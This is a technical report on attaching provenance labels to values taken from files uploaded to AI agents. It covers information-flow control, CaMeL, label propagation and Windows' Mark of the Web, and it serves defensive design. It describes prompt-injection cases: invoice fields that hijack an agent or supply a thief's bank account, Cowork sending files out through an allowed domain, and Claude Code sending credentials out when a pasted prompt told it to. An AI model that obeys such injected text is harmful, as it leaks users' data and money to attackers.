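# Provenance labels on uploaded files in AI agents: blocking irreversible actions and granting exceptions

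## Agents, uploaded files and the proposal to label them

A provenance label on an uploaded file is a machine-readable mark that an AI agent's software attaches to every value it takes from that file to record that the value came from an upload. Tallam and Miller (2025) proposed such a label, `from_user_upload`, in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. Under their proposal, data carrying the label may not reach an action that the company cannot fully undo, such as an email to an outside address, unless someone with authority grants an exception. The proposal belongs to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data, carries the labels through every computation and checks them before the data reaches a sensitive destination. Researchers have worked on information-flow control since the 1970s, but have applied it to agents built on language models only in the last few years.

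### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model plus software that lets the model call tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send an email or move money. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with arguments it has chosen. If the reply is a request, the software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Because every action passes through ordinary code before it happens, that code can block it.

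In the example used throughout this report, a clerk in an accounts department uploads a supplier's invoice as a PDF and asks the agent to pay it, record it in the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system and email the supplier a confirmation. The ERP system holds the company's records of suppliers, orders, accounts and payments. Five fields of the invoice matter in this example.

| Field | Content | Where the agent needs it |
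|---|---|---|
| `supplier_name` | the supplier's name | payment, ERP record, email |
| `amount` | 18,400 euros | payment, ERP record, email |
| `bank_account` | the account to pay | payment, ERP record |
| `contact_address` | the supplier's email address | recipient of the email |
| `note` | free text, such as a remark on delivery | nowhere |

### Instructions hidden in data

Before the model processes the invoice, the software joins the clerk's request and the text of the PDF into one string. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) traces the weakness of current models to this step, because the model handles all of its input as a single uniform sequence. The paper writes the step as P = Combine(T, C, f(I)), where P is the prompt that reaches the model, T is a template, C is the outside content, I is the user's instruction, and f(I) is the form the application gives that instruction. If C contains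 a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that the model will process while doing something else. In direct prompt injection, the instructions come from the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) makes this distinction and lists documents, web pages and emails as carriers of the indirect kind. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of those emails contains text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to a stranger.

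Developers train models to resist such text and put filters in front of them. These defences make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one red-teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an accounts department, since anyone can send it a hundred invoices.

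An attacker can use the invoice in two ways. The first is to hijack the task. The attacker writes an instruction in the `note` field, perhaps in type too faint for the clerk to notice, and the agent follows it by attaching the company's full supplier list to the confirmation email. The second is to supply a false value. The note is harmless, but the attacker has replaced the supplier's `bank_account` with his own, so the agent sends him 18,400 euros while carrying out the clerk's request correctly. A filter that looks for hidden instructions can't catch this, because the invoice contains none. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which worked on human clerks long before there were agents. A defence can therefore stop task hijacking completely and still do nothing about false values.

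### Why an upload is a special case

Security designs for agents usually sort text by where it comes from. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy and that an adversary can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. The invoice is hard to sort this way because the clerk uploaded it, but the supplier, or somebody who had got into the supplier's mailbox, wrote it. If the software pastes the text of the PDF into the clerk's message, the design treats the attacker's words as the clerk's own. If a tool reads the PDF instead, they arrive as a tool result, and the designer can at least mark them as untrusted.

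Official advice to users has the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for the company's office agent, defines a trust boundary as the set of sources that the user considers safe and under control, and gives personal files and company communications as examples. An invoice saved to the clerk's own folder is a personal file because of where it is stored, but it lies outside the boundary because an outsider wrote it.

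A test that Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026 showed how a trusted user can unknowingly pass an attack to an agent. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as direct injection, since the user supplied the text, and notes that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch. An uploaded file is like that pasted prompt, except that its text arrives separately from the user's message. Software cannot tell that a stranger wrote a paragraph the user pasted, but it can identify which text came from an uploaded PDF and record this in a label.

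### Labels, sources and sinks

In information-flow control, a source is a place where data enters the system. A sink is a tool, or a single argument of a tool, through which data leaves the agent or changes an outside system. In the example, the PDF is a source, and the payment, the ERP record and the email are sinks. The email's recipient and body can count as separate sinks because a wrong recipient and a wrong sentence do different kinds of harm.

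Labels come in two main kinds. An integrity label records who could have influenced a value, which determines whether the value may affect an action. A confidentiality label records who may read the value, which determines where the agent may send it. The invoice example mostly concerns integrity, because the danger comes from what an outsider put into the company's systems. A leaked supplier list would be a confidentiality problem.

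What makes labels useful is a fixed rule for combining them. The rule goes back to Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in agents, count among the foundations of the field. A lattice, for this purpose, is a set of labels with an order from less to more restrictive, written ⊑, and an operation called the join, written ⊔. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A result takes the join of the labels of its inputs. For integrity the simplest lattice has two members, with trusted ⊑ untrusted, so anything that mixes the two is untrusted:

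```
account = read_field(invoice, "bank_account")   # untrusted (from_user_upload)
text    = "We have paid account " + account     # trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
```

The fixed words in the second line came from a trusted plan and the digits came from the upload, so the whole sentence carries the upload label. Confidentiality labels combine in the same way. Each label is a set of permitted readers, and the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If the clerk and the purchasing manager may read one document, and the purchasing manager and the director may read another, only the purchasing manager may read a text that draws on both.

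Wang and colleagues distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the inputs that merely influenced it. An upload label records influence, so a genuine account number and a forged one get the same label.

### The planner and the quarantined model

Once a language model reads the invoice, the combination rule gives the invoice's label to the model's next output, because that output depends on everything in the model's input. The decision to call the payment tool therefore gets the same label. Costa and colleagues reach this conclusion in their email example, where the system blocks consequential actions, such as sending mail outside, once an untrusted email is in the model's context. In the clerk's task, the rule would let the agent read the invoice but not pay it.

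The software developer Simon Willison proposed a design that avoids this, the Dual LLM (large language model) pattern. It splits the agent's work between two models. The planner reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and only answers questions about it, without access to tools. The planner handles the answers as named variables without reading them.

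Some tasks do not fit this arrangement. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner cannot choose its next step until it has read those tasks. The invoice task fits well because the clerk's request already specifies the three actions.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, turns the pattern into a working system. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, and it is the system that Tallam and Miller set out to extend. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, gives a clear outline. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the clerk's request, such a program might look like this:

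```
inv = read_file("invoice.pdf")
d   = ask_quarantined(inv, ["supplier_name", "amount",
                            "bank_account", "contact_address"])
send_payment(to=d.bank_account, amount=d.amount)
create_erp_record(d.supplier_name, d.amount, d.bank_account)
send_email(to=d.contact_address, body="We have paid " + d.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It stores each value with tags, which the CaMeL papers call capabilities. The *Sources* tag records where the value came from, and the *Readers* tag records who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny.

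The split stops the crude form of task hijacking, because the planner finished the program before anyone opened the PDF and no sentence in the `note` field can add a sixth line. But the quarantined model still reads that field, and a sentence there can cause it to return the attacker's account number instead of the one printed on the invoice. *CaMeLoT* places the remaining danger there, because an injection can only alter the value bound to a variable. The tags and policies have to deal with that false value.

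Two other analyses support this division of labour. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through an untagged version of the split in which an injected email leads the quarantined model to quote private notes in its reply. The planner's program then sends the reply, as it was written to do. With CaMeL-style tags, the same program sends no such message, however the quarantined model behaves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces CaMeL in a small formal language and runs an email task on it. The injected text could not change the subject or body of the message, but the recipient's address came from the untrusted email and kept its untrusted label up to the send call. Costa and colleagues report a similar finding from experiments. With policy checks switched off, every planner they tested allowed practical attacks, including their own label-tracking system, FIDES.

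### What Tallam and Miller proposed

*Operationalizing CaMeL* first appeared in May 2025 and was revised on 3 July. It is a short technical response to CaMeL that lists weaknesses and suggests additions, such as screening the user's initial prompt and auditing the agent's output. The proposal on uploads takes up section 2.3, which is a few sentences long.

Tallam and Miller say that schema validation is not enough for documents that users supply. Schema validation checks only the form of a value, such as whether an amount is a number or an account number has the right number of digits. A thief's account number passes if it is correctly formatted. They therefore suggest that every value extracted from such a file carry a provenance tag, such as `from_user_upload`. Policies can then keep tagged data out of irreversible actions, such as sending external emails or modifying ERP systems, unless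 its use is explicitly authorised through a privileged "grant-exception" mechanism. They add that the design mirrors Jif and Flow-Caml, two programming languages whose compilers reject programs that move data in ways the labels forbid.

Applied strictly, the rule stops the clerk's task at every useful step, because the program above sends uploaded values to the bank, the ERP system and an outside email address. Payments are not among the two examples in section 2.3, but a settled transfer is at least as hard to reverse as a sent email. All three actions would then have to wait for an exception grant, which is a recorded decision by an authorised party that lets specified labelled data reach a specified sink.

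The proposal's additions to CaMeL are fairly narrow. CaMeL already records where each value came from and consults a policy before each tool call, so in principle a company could write the upload rule as one more CaMeL policy. The proposal adds a category for uploads, a test of whether the action can be undone, and an official way to make exceptions. The category is arguably the most useful addition, since designers must then decide how to treat uploads, which would otherwise carry the user's authority.

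Tallam and Miller neither implemented nor tested the label. They do not say whether it means that the user vouches for the file or that a stranger may have written it, which would call for different policies. Nor do they say whether a summary of the invoice inherits the label, whether an email to a colleague counts as irreversible, who may grant exceptions, or how long a grant lasts. Elsewhere in the paper they sort actions into three risk tiers, but they do not connect the tiers to the label. The scholarship is also loose in places. For example, the bibliography entry for CaMeL gives a different paper, on the poisoning of training data. Their proposal is best taken as a sketch, and the working detail has to come from information-flow research, both the older work on programming languages and the recent systems for agents.

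### The Claude Cowork case

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration of the kind of attack that worried Tallam and Miller. Cowork is an agent for general office work that can read a folder on the user's computer. Willison (2026) noted the demonstration on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

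PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and then uploads a text document found online that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis of the folder, the agent follows those instructions and sends one of the confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account. No step required human approval. Cowork blocked most outside network addresses but had to allow Anthropic's own, and the agent sent the file through one of those. PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and achieved the same kind of theft with the stronger Opus 4.5 in a second scenario, where the user uploads a malicious integration guide.

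The flaw predates Cowork. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger had disclosed it earlier, and Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025. At launch, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and watch for suspicious behaviour, which left much of the burden with them. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that within days the company promised to update Cowork's virtual machine, the sealed environment in which the agent's code runs.

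Anthropic's fix, which it described in May 2026, is a small provenance check. The attacker's document had contained an access key for the attacker's account, and the agent had used it. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token Anthropic issued to that session, and rejects any other key. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) concludes more generally that allowing an agent to contact a domain also allows it to use every function the domain offers.

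The upload label would have applied to the same access key, which came from an uploaded file and became an argument of a call that sent data outside. The proposed rule blocks that flow. But the rule would have needed an interpreter to carry the label from the document to the command, and Cowork, as PromptArmor describes it, did not have one. The model read the document directly and wrote the command itself.

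Blocking one route for leaking data also leaves the others open. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a later attack in which a poisoned file led Microsoft's agent to leak data through emails and Teams messages that the system approved automatically. The email route is very nearly the email sink in the proposal. The attack had a high success rate with models including Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted nearly all single attempts on the benchmark. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes another successful attack by Rehberger in 2026, through a web page that he had asked the agent to summarise.

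Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has run new Cowork tasks on its Pro and Max plans on its own servers, in a temporary environment that it removes when the session ends. Anthropic says this isolation does not limit what the agent reads or does. Its help page also lists training against injections, classifiers that scan untrusted content, a safety review of each action in the automatic mode, and a mandatory prompt before permanent deletion. None of these measures tracks which file a value came from. Anthropic recommends manual approval where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages or making purchases. It describes the chance of a successful attack as "still non-zero" and advises users not to give the agent access to sensitive files such as financial documents, which include the clerk's invoice.

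## What the upload label says and how it is attached

Tallam and Miller do not define the upload label. For the invoice task, it is enough to say that a value carries `from_user_upload` if the agent's software read any part of it from a file that arrived through the upload channel, or computed it from a value that already carries the label. Ordinary code can check this without interpreting the file's contents, because the same code received the upload and started the parser.

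The definition does not cover who wrote the file, whether its contents are correct or who may see them. Readers can easily assume that the word "upload" implies all of this, so comparing the claims side by side is useful.

| Claim | The clerk's invoice | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplied the file | True | The record of the clerk's logged-in session |
| The user wrote the file | False: the supplier or an impostor wrote it | An edit history or a signature |
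| The contents are true | Unknown | The company's own supplier records, or a call to a known phone number |
| The contents are confidential | Partly: the price and bank details are not public | The company's access rules, or its contract with the supplier |

An upload establishes only that the user supplied the file. Who wrote the file, whether it is accurate and whether it is public are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, a clerk can write a false expense claim, and a supplier's printed catalogue can be accurate and public even though no one at the company wrote it. Accuracy can also vary within a file. A forged invoice may well have four correct fields and one false one, because the thief started from a real invoice.

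### The trouble with the word "user"

Many agent designs give the user's messages authority. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the model should obey user and developer instructions except in certain categories of request. Costa and colleagues trust user messages by default, and Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, count authenticated user input among the trusted origins. This is reasonable for a sentence the clerk typed, but someone writing policies alongside such rules could easily group `from_user_upload` with the trusted sources, even though the label's purpose is to keep uploads out of that group.

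A default setting can make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, which includes a version of FIDES, defines trusted content as data that the developer controls. The framework treats unlabelled content as public, and as trusted unless it is tool output. It therefore trusts the invoice if a developer pastes its text into the clerk's message and forgets the label, but not if a tool reads it. Microsoft (2026) calls a trusted public string "the safe default" in its announcement of the feature, which is right only for strings the developer wrote. Microsoft's general safety guidance for the framework is more cautious and advises developers to distrust arguments chosen by a model, as they would user input in a web application.

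Strands Agents, another framework, has a more direct version of the problem. Its agents treat the message history as trusted input, according to its *Trusted Message History*. In the Python version, if the latest message contains a block formatted as a tool call, the agent runs that tool without consulting the model. If software copied structured content from an upload into the history, the agent could run a tool call contained in the file.

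OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume by default that a file attached to any message contains untrusted data, and to treat instructions inside the file as information. Under this rule, the clerk's authority covers the request but not the attached PDF. *Prompt injection*, a help page for the personal agent OpenClaw, similarly advises treating the content as a threat as well as the sender, and attachments as hostile by default.

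### The agent as a confused deputy

Computer security has an older name, the confused deputy, for a program that uses its own authority to act on somebody else's data. Rajani, Garg and Rezk retell the standard example in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. A compiler service takes the names of a source file and an output file, and also writes to a billing file that its callers may not touch. A caller gives the name of the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it because it has the right to write there. The compiler is a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for a write that the caller chose but had no right to make.

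In the invoice task, the agent is the deputy. The company allows it to pay suppliers. No supplier can reach the company's bank directly, but whoever wrote `bank_account` decides where the money goes. A check on whether the agent may make payments passes, as the compiler's permission check did.

The classic remedy is a capability, a reference that carries the right to use the thing it refers to. (CaMeL uses the word differently, for tags on data.) A caller with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to hand over. Rajani and colleagues prove in a small formal language that capabilities stop many of these attacks but not all, because an attacker can also influence the deputy's choice of target without naming one. They identify restrictions on the language that would let capabilities stop all these attacks, but concede that the restricted language would be almost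 useless in practice. Tracking the provenance of values stops all these attacks with fewer restrictions, and also tracking influence through the program's control flow removes the remaining restrictions.

The upload label is provenance tracking of this kind. It lets a payment policy distinguish an account number that the company chose from one that came from the invoice. Rajani and colleagues also let part of a program declare that it is willing to act on another party's behalf, in which case it no longer counts as confused. An exception grant plays much the same role for a labelled value.

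### Two readings of the label

If the upload label describes integrity, it means outsiders may have written the value. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists a value's possible writers, and a result's list is the union of its inputs' lists. For the invoice, the list should be "anyone", because the software cannot know who handled the PDF before the clerk did. If the upload label describes confidentiality, it means the value belongs to the clerk or the company, and only certain people may see it.

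The name `from_user_upload` fits both readings, and so does the ban on external emails. But they lead to different decisions about the confirmation email.

| Email | If outsiders may have written the value | If the value belongs to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The amount, to the address printed on the invoice | Block, because an outsider chose the recipient | Allow only if company records link the address to the supplier |
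| The amount, to the supplier's address in the ERP system | Allow, if the policy accepts uploaded data in the body | Allow, because the supplier may know its own price |
| The amount, to a rival supplier whose address the clerk typed | Allow, on the same condition | Block, because the rival may not see the price |

The condition about the body comes from a rule that Costa and colleagues suggest for messages. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from trusted sources, but the text may draw on untrusted ones, such as a web search. Their confidentiality rule checks only whether the recipients are allowed to read the text. They point out that this rule alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, though it limits what an injection can leak.

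A leak of this sort does not require an attacker or incorrect data. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes next, so the software does not let it reply to Marco on its own.

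The confidentiality reading also requires different information when the software attaches the label. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, which registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people authorised to receive it. It can get this information from sources such as email sender fields, document access lists and contact databases. Code outside the agent's model then checks every outgoing write. In simulated attacks, 0–3.3% of sensitive items leaked, while the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences. A separate model still decides whether a doubtful message reveals a protected record, so the protection depends on that model's judgement. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model, and FlowSeal's rules give no grounds for blocking a payment into a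 thief's account.

A usable label therefore needs separate entries for integrity and confidentiality. The format in Microsoft's article has both, and a sample policy for chat messages uses them together. Under this policy, the software sends a message if the decision to send it was based only on trusted data, or if every member of the channel is allowed to read the content. Otherwise it asks a person. A single upload flag could not support this policy because it contains no list of readers.

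A file's trust label can't always be derived from its access label. GitHub's tool server, as Microsoft describes it, labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This treats restricted access as a sign of trustworthy authorship, which may work for source code but not for an invoice in the clerk's own folder, since an outsider may have written it.

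### Hard cases

A spreadsheet that the clerk made still gets the label because it was uploaded. The clerk may be its only author, but the software can't verify this, and the clerk may have pasted in data from elsewhere, such as account numbers from last week's supplier emails. Under the strict rule, neither the clerk's own figures nor the invoice's can be used in a payment, and an employee could fairly find this absurd.

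A contract usually has several authors. The company's lawyer may have drafted one clause and the supplier's lawyer rewritten another, both starting from someone else's template. A label on the whole file has to list them all. Labels on single clauses would be more informative, but they depend on an edit history stored in the file, which the last person to save the file could have changed. The history is much better evidence when the contract was edited in a system that the company controls. Corcoran, Swamy and Hicks describe such a system, a wiki, in *Combining Provenance and Security Policies in a Web-based Document Management System*. The wiki wraps every function that can change a page, so each edit adds an entry with the operation, the user, the date and time, the IP address and the source of the text.

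A valid digital signature on the supplier's invoice supplies some of the missing evidence, because it shows that the holder of a particular private key signed these exact bytes. If the company had already linked that key to the supplier, it can replace "anyone" in the list of possible writers with the supplier. The signature does not show that the account number is right. A thief who has broken into the supplier's invoicing system can get false details signed, and a thief with his own certificate can sign his own forgery. Software can also append changes to a PDF after signing, so the parser must read the version that the signature covers. A signed invoice keeps its upload label because the signature does not change how the file arrived.

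If the clerk uploaded a file to a shared drive last month and the agent fetches it with a tool now, a label that existed only in last month's session is gone. The drive therefore has to store the label with the file. Colleagues may also have edited the document since, in which case everyone with editing rights joins the list of possible writers. Corcoran and colleagues keep a passage's history attached even when a user copies it to another page. Sensitivity labels, which companies use to mark documents as confidential, can also get lost. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns that, without the right configuration, agents become a "label-stripping mechanism".

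The most awkward case is a file of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the accounts department's month-end procedure. OpenClaw lists the request "Read this file/URL and do exactly what it says" as a warning sign, but people also have good reasons to make it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as an open research challenge. Agents often have to accept new instructions while they work, but the source of an instruction is hard to assess, whereas a browser usually loads a script from an explicit address.

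Under the definition, the label stays on the file. The clerk's wish to have the procedure followed is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for some use, and the software should record it separately. If the software ties the endorsement to one version of the file and one task, the clerk's approval won't cover a procedure that is altered next month. The endorsement doesn't show that the clerk has read the procedure, since the Anthropic employee who pasted a researcher's prompt into Claude Code had also, in a sense, endorsed that prompt.

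### From the file to the field

The software attaches the label in five steps, which for the invoice's account number run as follows.

1. **Upload record.** The server receives the PDF in the clerk's logged-in session and stores the account name, the time and the channel. This happens before any model sees the file.
2. **File hash.** The server computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only these exact bytes produce. Renaming the file leaves the hash unchanged, and editing it changes the hash, so the software can recognise an altered copy.
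3. **Parsing or OCR.** If the PDF contains text, a parser extracts it with page numbers and positions. If the PDF is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into text and may misread a digit. The server notes which program it used.
4. **Extracted field.** The quarantined model, or a template for this supplier's invoices, selects the string that goes into `bank_account`. Ordinary code then checks that the string really appears at the recorded position. The check matters because the model has read the attacker's text and may return an account number that appears nowhere on the page.
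5. **Label record.** The code writes a record for the value and stores it where the agent cannot change it.

No model should write the label, because a quarantined model that could label its own output could be manipulated into labelling it as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts labels, and the mechanisms that carry and check them, in the trusted computing base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The paper excludes the model from that set.

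A record for the account number might look like this:

```
{
  "value_id": "v-0031",
  "field": "$.invoice.bank_account",
  "value": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "origin": "from_user_upload",
  "upload": {
    "file": "invoice.pdf",
    "sha256": "9f2c...e1",
    "uploaded_by": "clerk-17",
    "uploaded_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:22Z"
  },
  "extraction": {
    "page": 1,
    "position": [72, 655, 310, 671],
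    "parser": "pdf-text",
    "visible_on_page": true
  },
  "integrity": {"level": "untrusted", "possible_writers": ["anyone"]},
  "confidentiality": {"readers": ["accounts-dept", "supplier-2208"]},
  "depends_on": ["upload-5512"],
  "authentication_code": "b71a...04"
}
```

The record lists the clerk as the uploader, not the author, and has no entry for whether the number is correct. The software must use the company's own purchase order to include the supplier among the permitted readers. If it used `supplier_name`, someone who forged an invoice could decide who may read the reply. Corcoran and colleagues note that provenance information can itself be sensitive. This record contains an employee's identifier and working hours, which should not appear in an email to the supplier.

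### Authenticating the record

The last line of the record protects it against forgery. Yocam and colleagues use a keyed hash, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Their software sits between agents and tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls. When a tool returns a value, the software records the value, the tool, the trust label, the origin and the inputs, and adds the code. The agent gets only a reference number. If an agent passes on a record after changing "untrusted" to "trusted", the code no longer matches the record.

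A supplier's signature on the invoice concerns who wrote the file, while the company's code on the label record shows that nobody has changed the company's notes about the file since its software made them.

The keyed hash does not guarantee that a record belongs to the action it is presented with. Yocam and colleagues tested a compromised agent that held a genuine trusted record for a harmless configuration file. The agent presented that record when it asked to export secrets, although the decision to export came from an untrusted source. A checker that relied on the presented record allowed the export. The full system blocked it, because the layer keeps its own list of everything untrusted that has entered the agent's context. When they switched off the keyed hash, the list still protected the original system, but a remote checker without access to the list accepted a forged record. A company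 that passes labelled values to another company's agent would need both the keyed hash and the list.

### Labels per file, page or field

The simplest scheme puts one label on the file and applies it to everything inside. This leaves no part unlabeled, but it cannot record that a supplier may see an amount but not a clerk's handwritten comment beside it. Labeling each page is useful when one PDF contains several documents, such as a scan of the day's post. Otherwise a page is a poor unit, because two people may write on the same one.

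Labels can be much finer. The wiki that Corcoran and colleagues built accepts a label on any block of text, from a whole page down to a single word. A block without its own access label inherits that of the nearest labelled block around it. Microsoft's format attaches labels to single fields or arguments. A label on a field also applies to everything nested inside it and to any unlabelled container around it. Finer labels mean more to store and keep consistent, and Corcoran and colleagues describe their storage as fairly inefficient. GitHub's server uses coarser labels, one for each tool result.

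For the invoice, field labels don't make any field more trustworthy. All five fields came from the same PDF, so anyone who could forge the note could also forge the account number. The labels do let the software track each value separately and set a different list of readers for each. They are more useful when a result mixes sources, such as an ERP record that contains a company-verified account number and a supplier's comment. Microsoft's framework lets a tool label the two separately, so the planner receives the verified number while the comment stays hidden. A single label on the whole record would mark the verified number as untrusted too.

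### Content that the clerk does not see

The page the clerk sees can differ from the file content the parser reads. A PDF can contain white text on a white background, or a scanned image with an invisible text layer that does not match it. It also has title and author metadata that few people check. A PDF can contain other files too. The European e-invoice formats ZUGFeRD and Factur-X embed a machine-readable copy of the invoice in the PDF, so a forger could leave the correct account number on the page and put his own in the embedded copy. Many invoices also print a QR code containing the payment details, which the clerk, who will later have to judge any request for an exception, cannot read by eye.

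All of this content needs the upload label, including text that exists only after a program has decoded it. Yocam and colleagues studied an extreme case, an instruction hidden in the logo of an email signature. They hid it in three ways, two that slightly alter the image data and one that uses the metadata, and combined each with eight ways of disguising the wording. All 24 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. A keyword scanner and a pattern matcher each missed 15. The labelling system blocked all 24. A simpler label tracker without keyed hashes also blocked them all, as long as the data stayed within one system. The blocking code worked as designed on attacks its developers chose, but the test didn't measure how often such attacks would occur. The agents also ran on a very small model, so the results don't establish how often the attacks would deceive a large commercial one.

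Their rule marks a tool's output as untrusted if the tool is a decoder, such as an OCR program or a metadata reader, or if any of its inputs was untrusted. If the system labels every uploaded file on arrival, the condition on inputs is enough for the invoice, because the text from the QR code inherits the PDF's label. The condition on decoders covers images that came in without a label, as the logo did. This second condition works only if the list of decoders is complete, and it also marks text from the company's own scanned forms as untrusted.

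### Mark of the Web

Windows has had a label for the origin of files for more than twenty years. The Mark of the Web takes its name from a comment that Internet Explorer wrote into saved web pages. Since Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004, browsers and mail programs have attached a small piece of text to files from the internet:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

Zone 3 is the internet. Newer versions of Windows can add the address the file was downloaded from. Windows keeps the text in an alternate data stream, a second body of data that belongs to the file but does not appear when a user opens it.

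Windows warns the user before running a marked program, and its SmartScreen feature checks the program's reputation. Microsoft Office opens marked documents in Protected View, a read-only mode, and since 2022 has blocked macros in them by default. The mark is an integrity label in the sense used here, because a harmless invoice and a malicious one both get `ZoneId=3`.

The mark can be lost because it is stored beside the file's content, so every program that copies or unpacks the file has to carry it along. USB sticks with the common FAT32 and exFAT formats cannot store the mark. When a user downloads an archive, the mark is on the archive, and the unpacking program must copy it to each file inside. The popular program 7-Zip added an option to do this in 2022 but left it off by default. Disk images had a similar gap, because Windows opened an image as if it were a separate drive and did not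 pass the mark to its contents. Attackers exploited this by sending malware in disk images until Microsoft changed the behaviour in November 2022.

Several failures have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE).

| Vulnerability | How the protection failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-41049 | Windows could not write the mark on a file that a ZIP archive listed as read-only | November 2022 |
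| CVE-2022-44698 | A malformed signature caused an error in SmartScreen, and Windows ran the marked file without a warning | December 2022 |
| CVE-2023-24880 | A variant of the malformed signature got past the previous fix | March 2023 |
| CVE-2024-38217 | Windows tidied up a malformed shortcut file and dropped the mark before checking it | September 2024 |
| CVE-2025-0411 | 7-Zip did not pass the mark to files in an archive inside another archive | 7-Zip 24.09, November 2024 |

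In the two SmartScreen cases the mark was in place, but the check hit an error and let the file through. An agent's policy check should refuse the call when it hits an error. In the other three cases the mark disappeared while a program unpacked or rewrote the file. An agent's software also unpacks and rewrites files, such as when it opens an archive of invoices or converts a document to plain text, and it has to copy the upload label each time.

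Uploading a file also removes the Mark of the Web. A browser sends only the file's main contents, so the stream with the mark stays on the clerk's computer. That computer may still have a record that the invoice came from the internet and the clerk's spreadsheet did not, but the agent's server receives both files without that information.

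## How the label follows data through an agent

An agent rarely uses an uploaded value exactly as the parser returned it. It copies the account number into a payment request, puts the supplier's name into a greeting and asks a model to summarise the note. Propagation is the rules that determine which labels these results carry. If one rule is missing, values computed from that step onward can lose the label, and every later check will treat them as trusted.

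### The rule for one step

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, state the rule in one line. SPA is an agent design for systems that keep results from one request to the next. For a step with inputs x1 to xn, the label is:

```
label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(xn)
```

The symbol ⊔ is the join, so a single untrusted input makes the whole step untrusted. The term pc is the control-context label, the label of the information that determined that this step would run. The abbreviation comes from "program counter", the part of a processor that tracks the next instruction.

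The following lines apply the rule to the invoice. All five results carry the upload label.

```
acct  = d.bank_account                          # copying
fee   = d.amount * 0.02                         # arithmetic
hello = "Dear " + d.supplier_name               # string building
gist  = ask_quarantined(inv, "Summarise this")  # model call
rec   = find_supplier(d.supplier_name)          # tool result
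```

The label on a step's output depends on which inputs the step had, however little they affected the result. If the fee rate were zero, `fee` would be zero for every invoice and would still carry the label. For the model call, Girrens and Wang give the summary the label of the text it summarises. Otherwise an attacker's sentence could lose its untrusted label by passing through the quarantined model.

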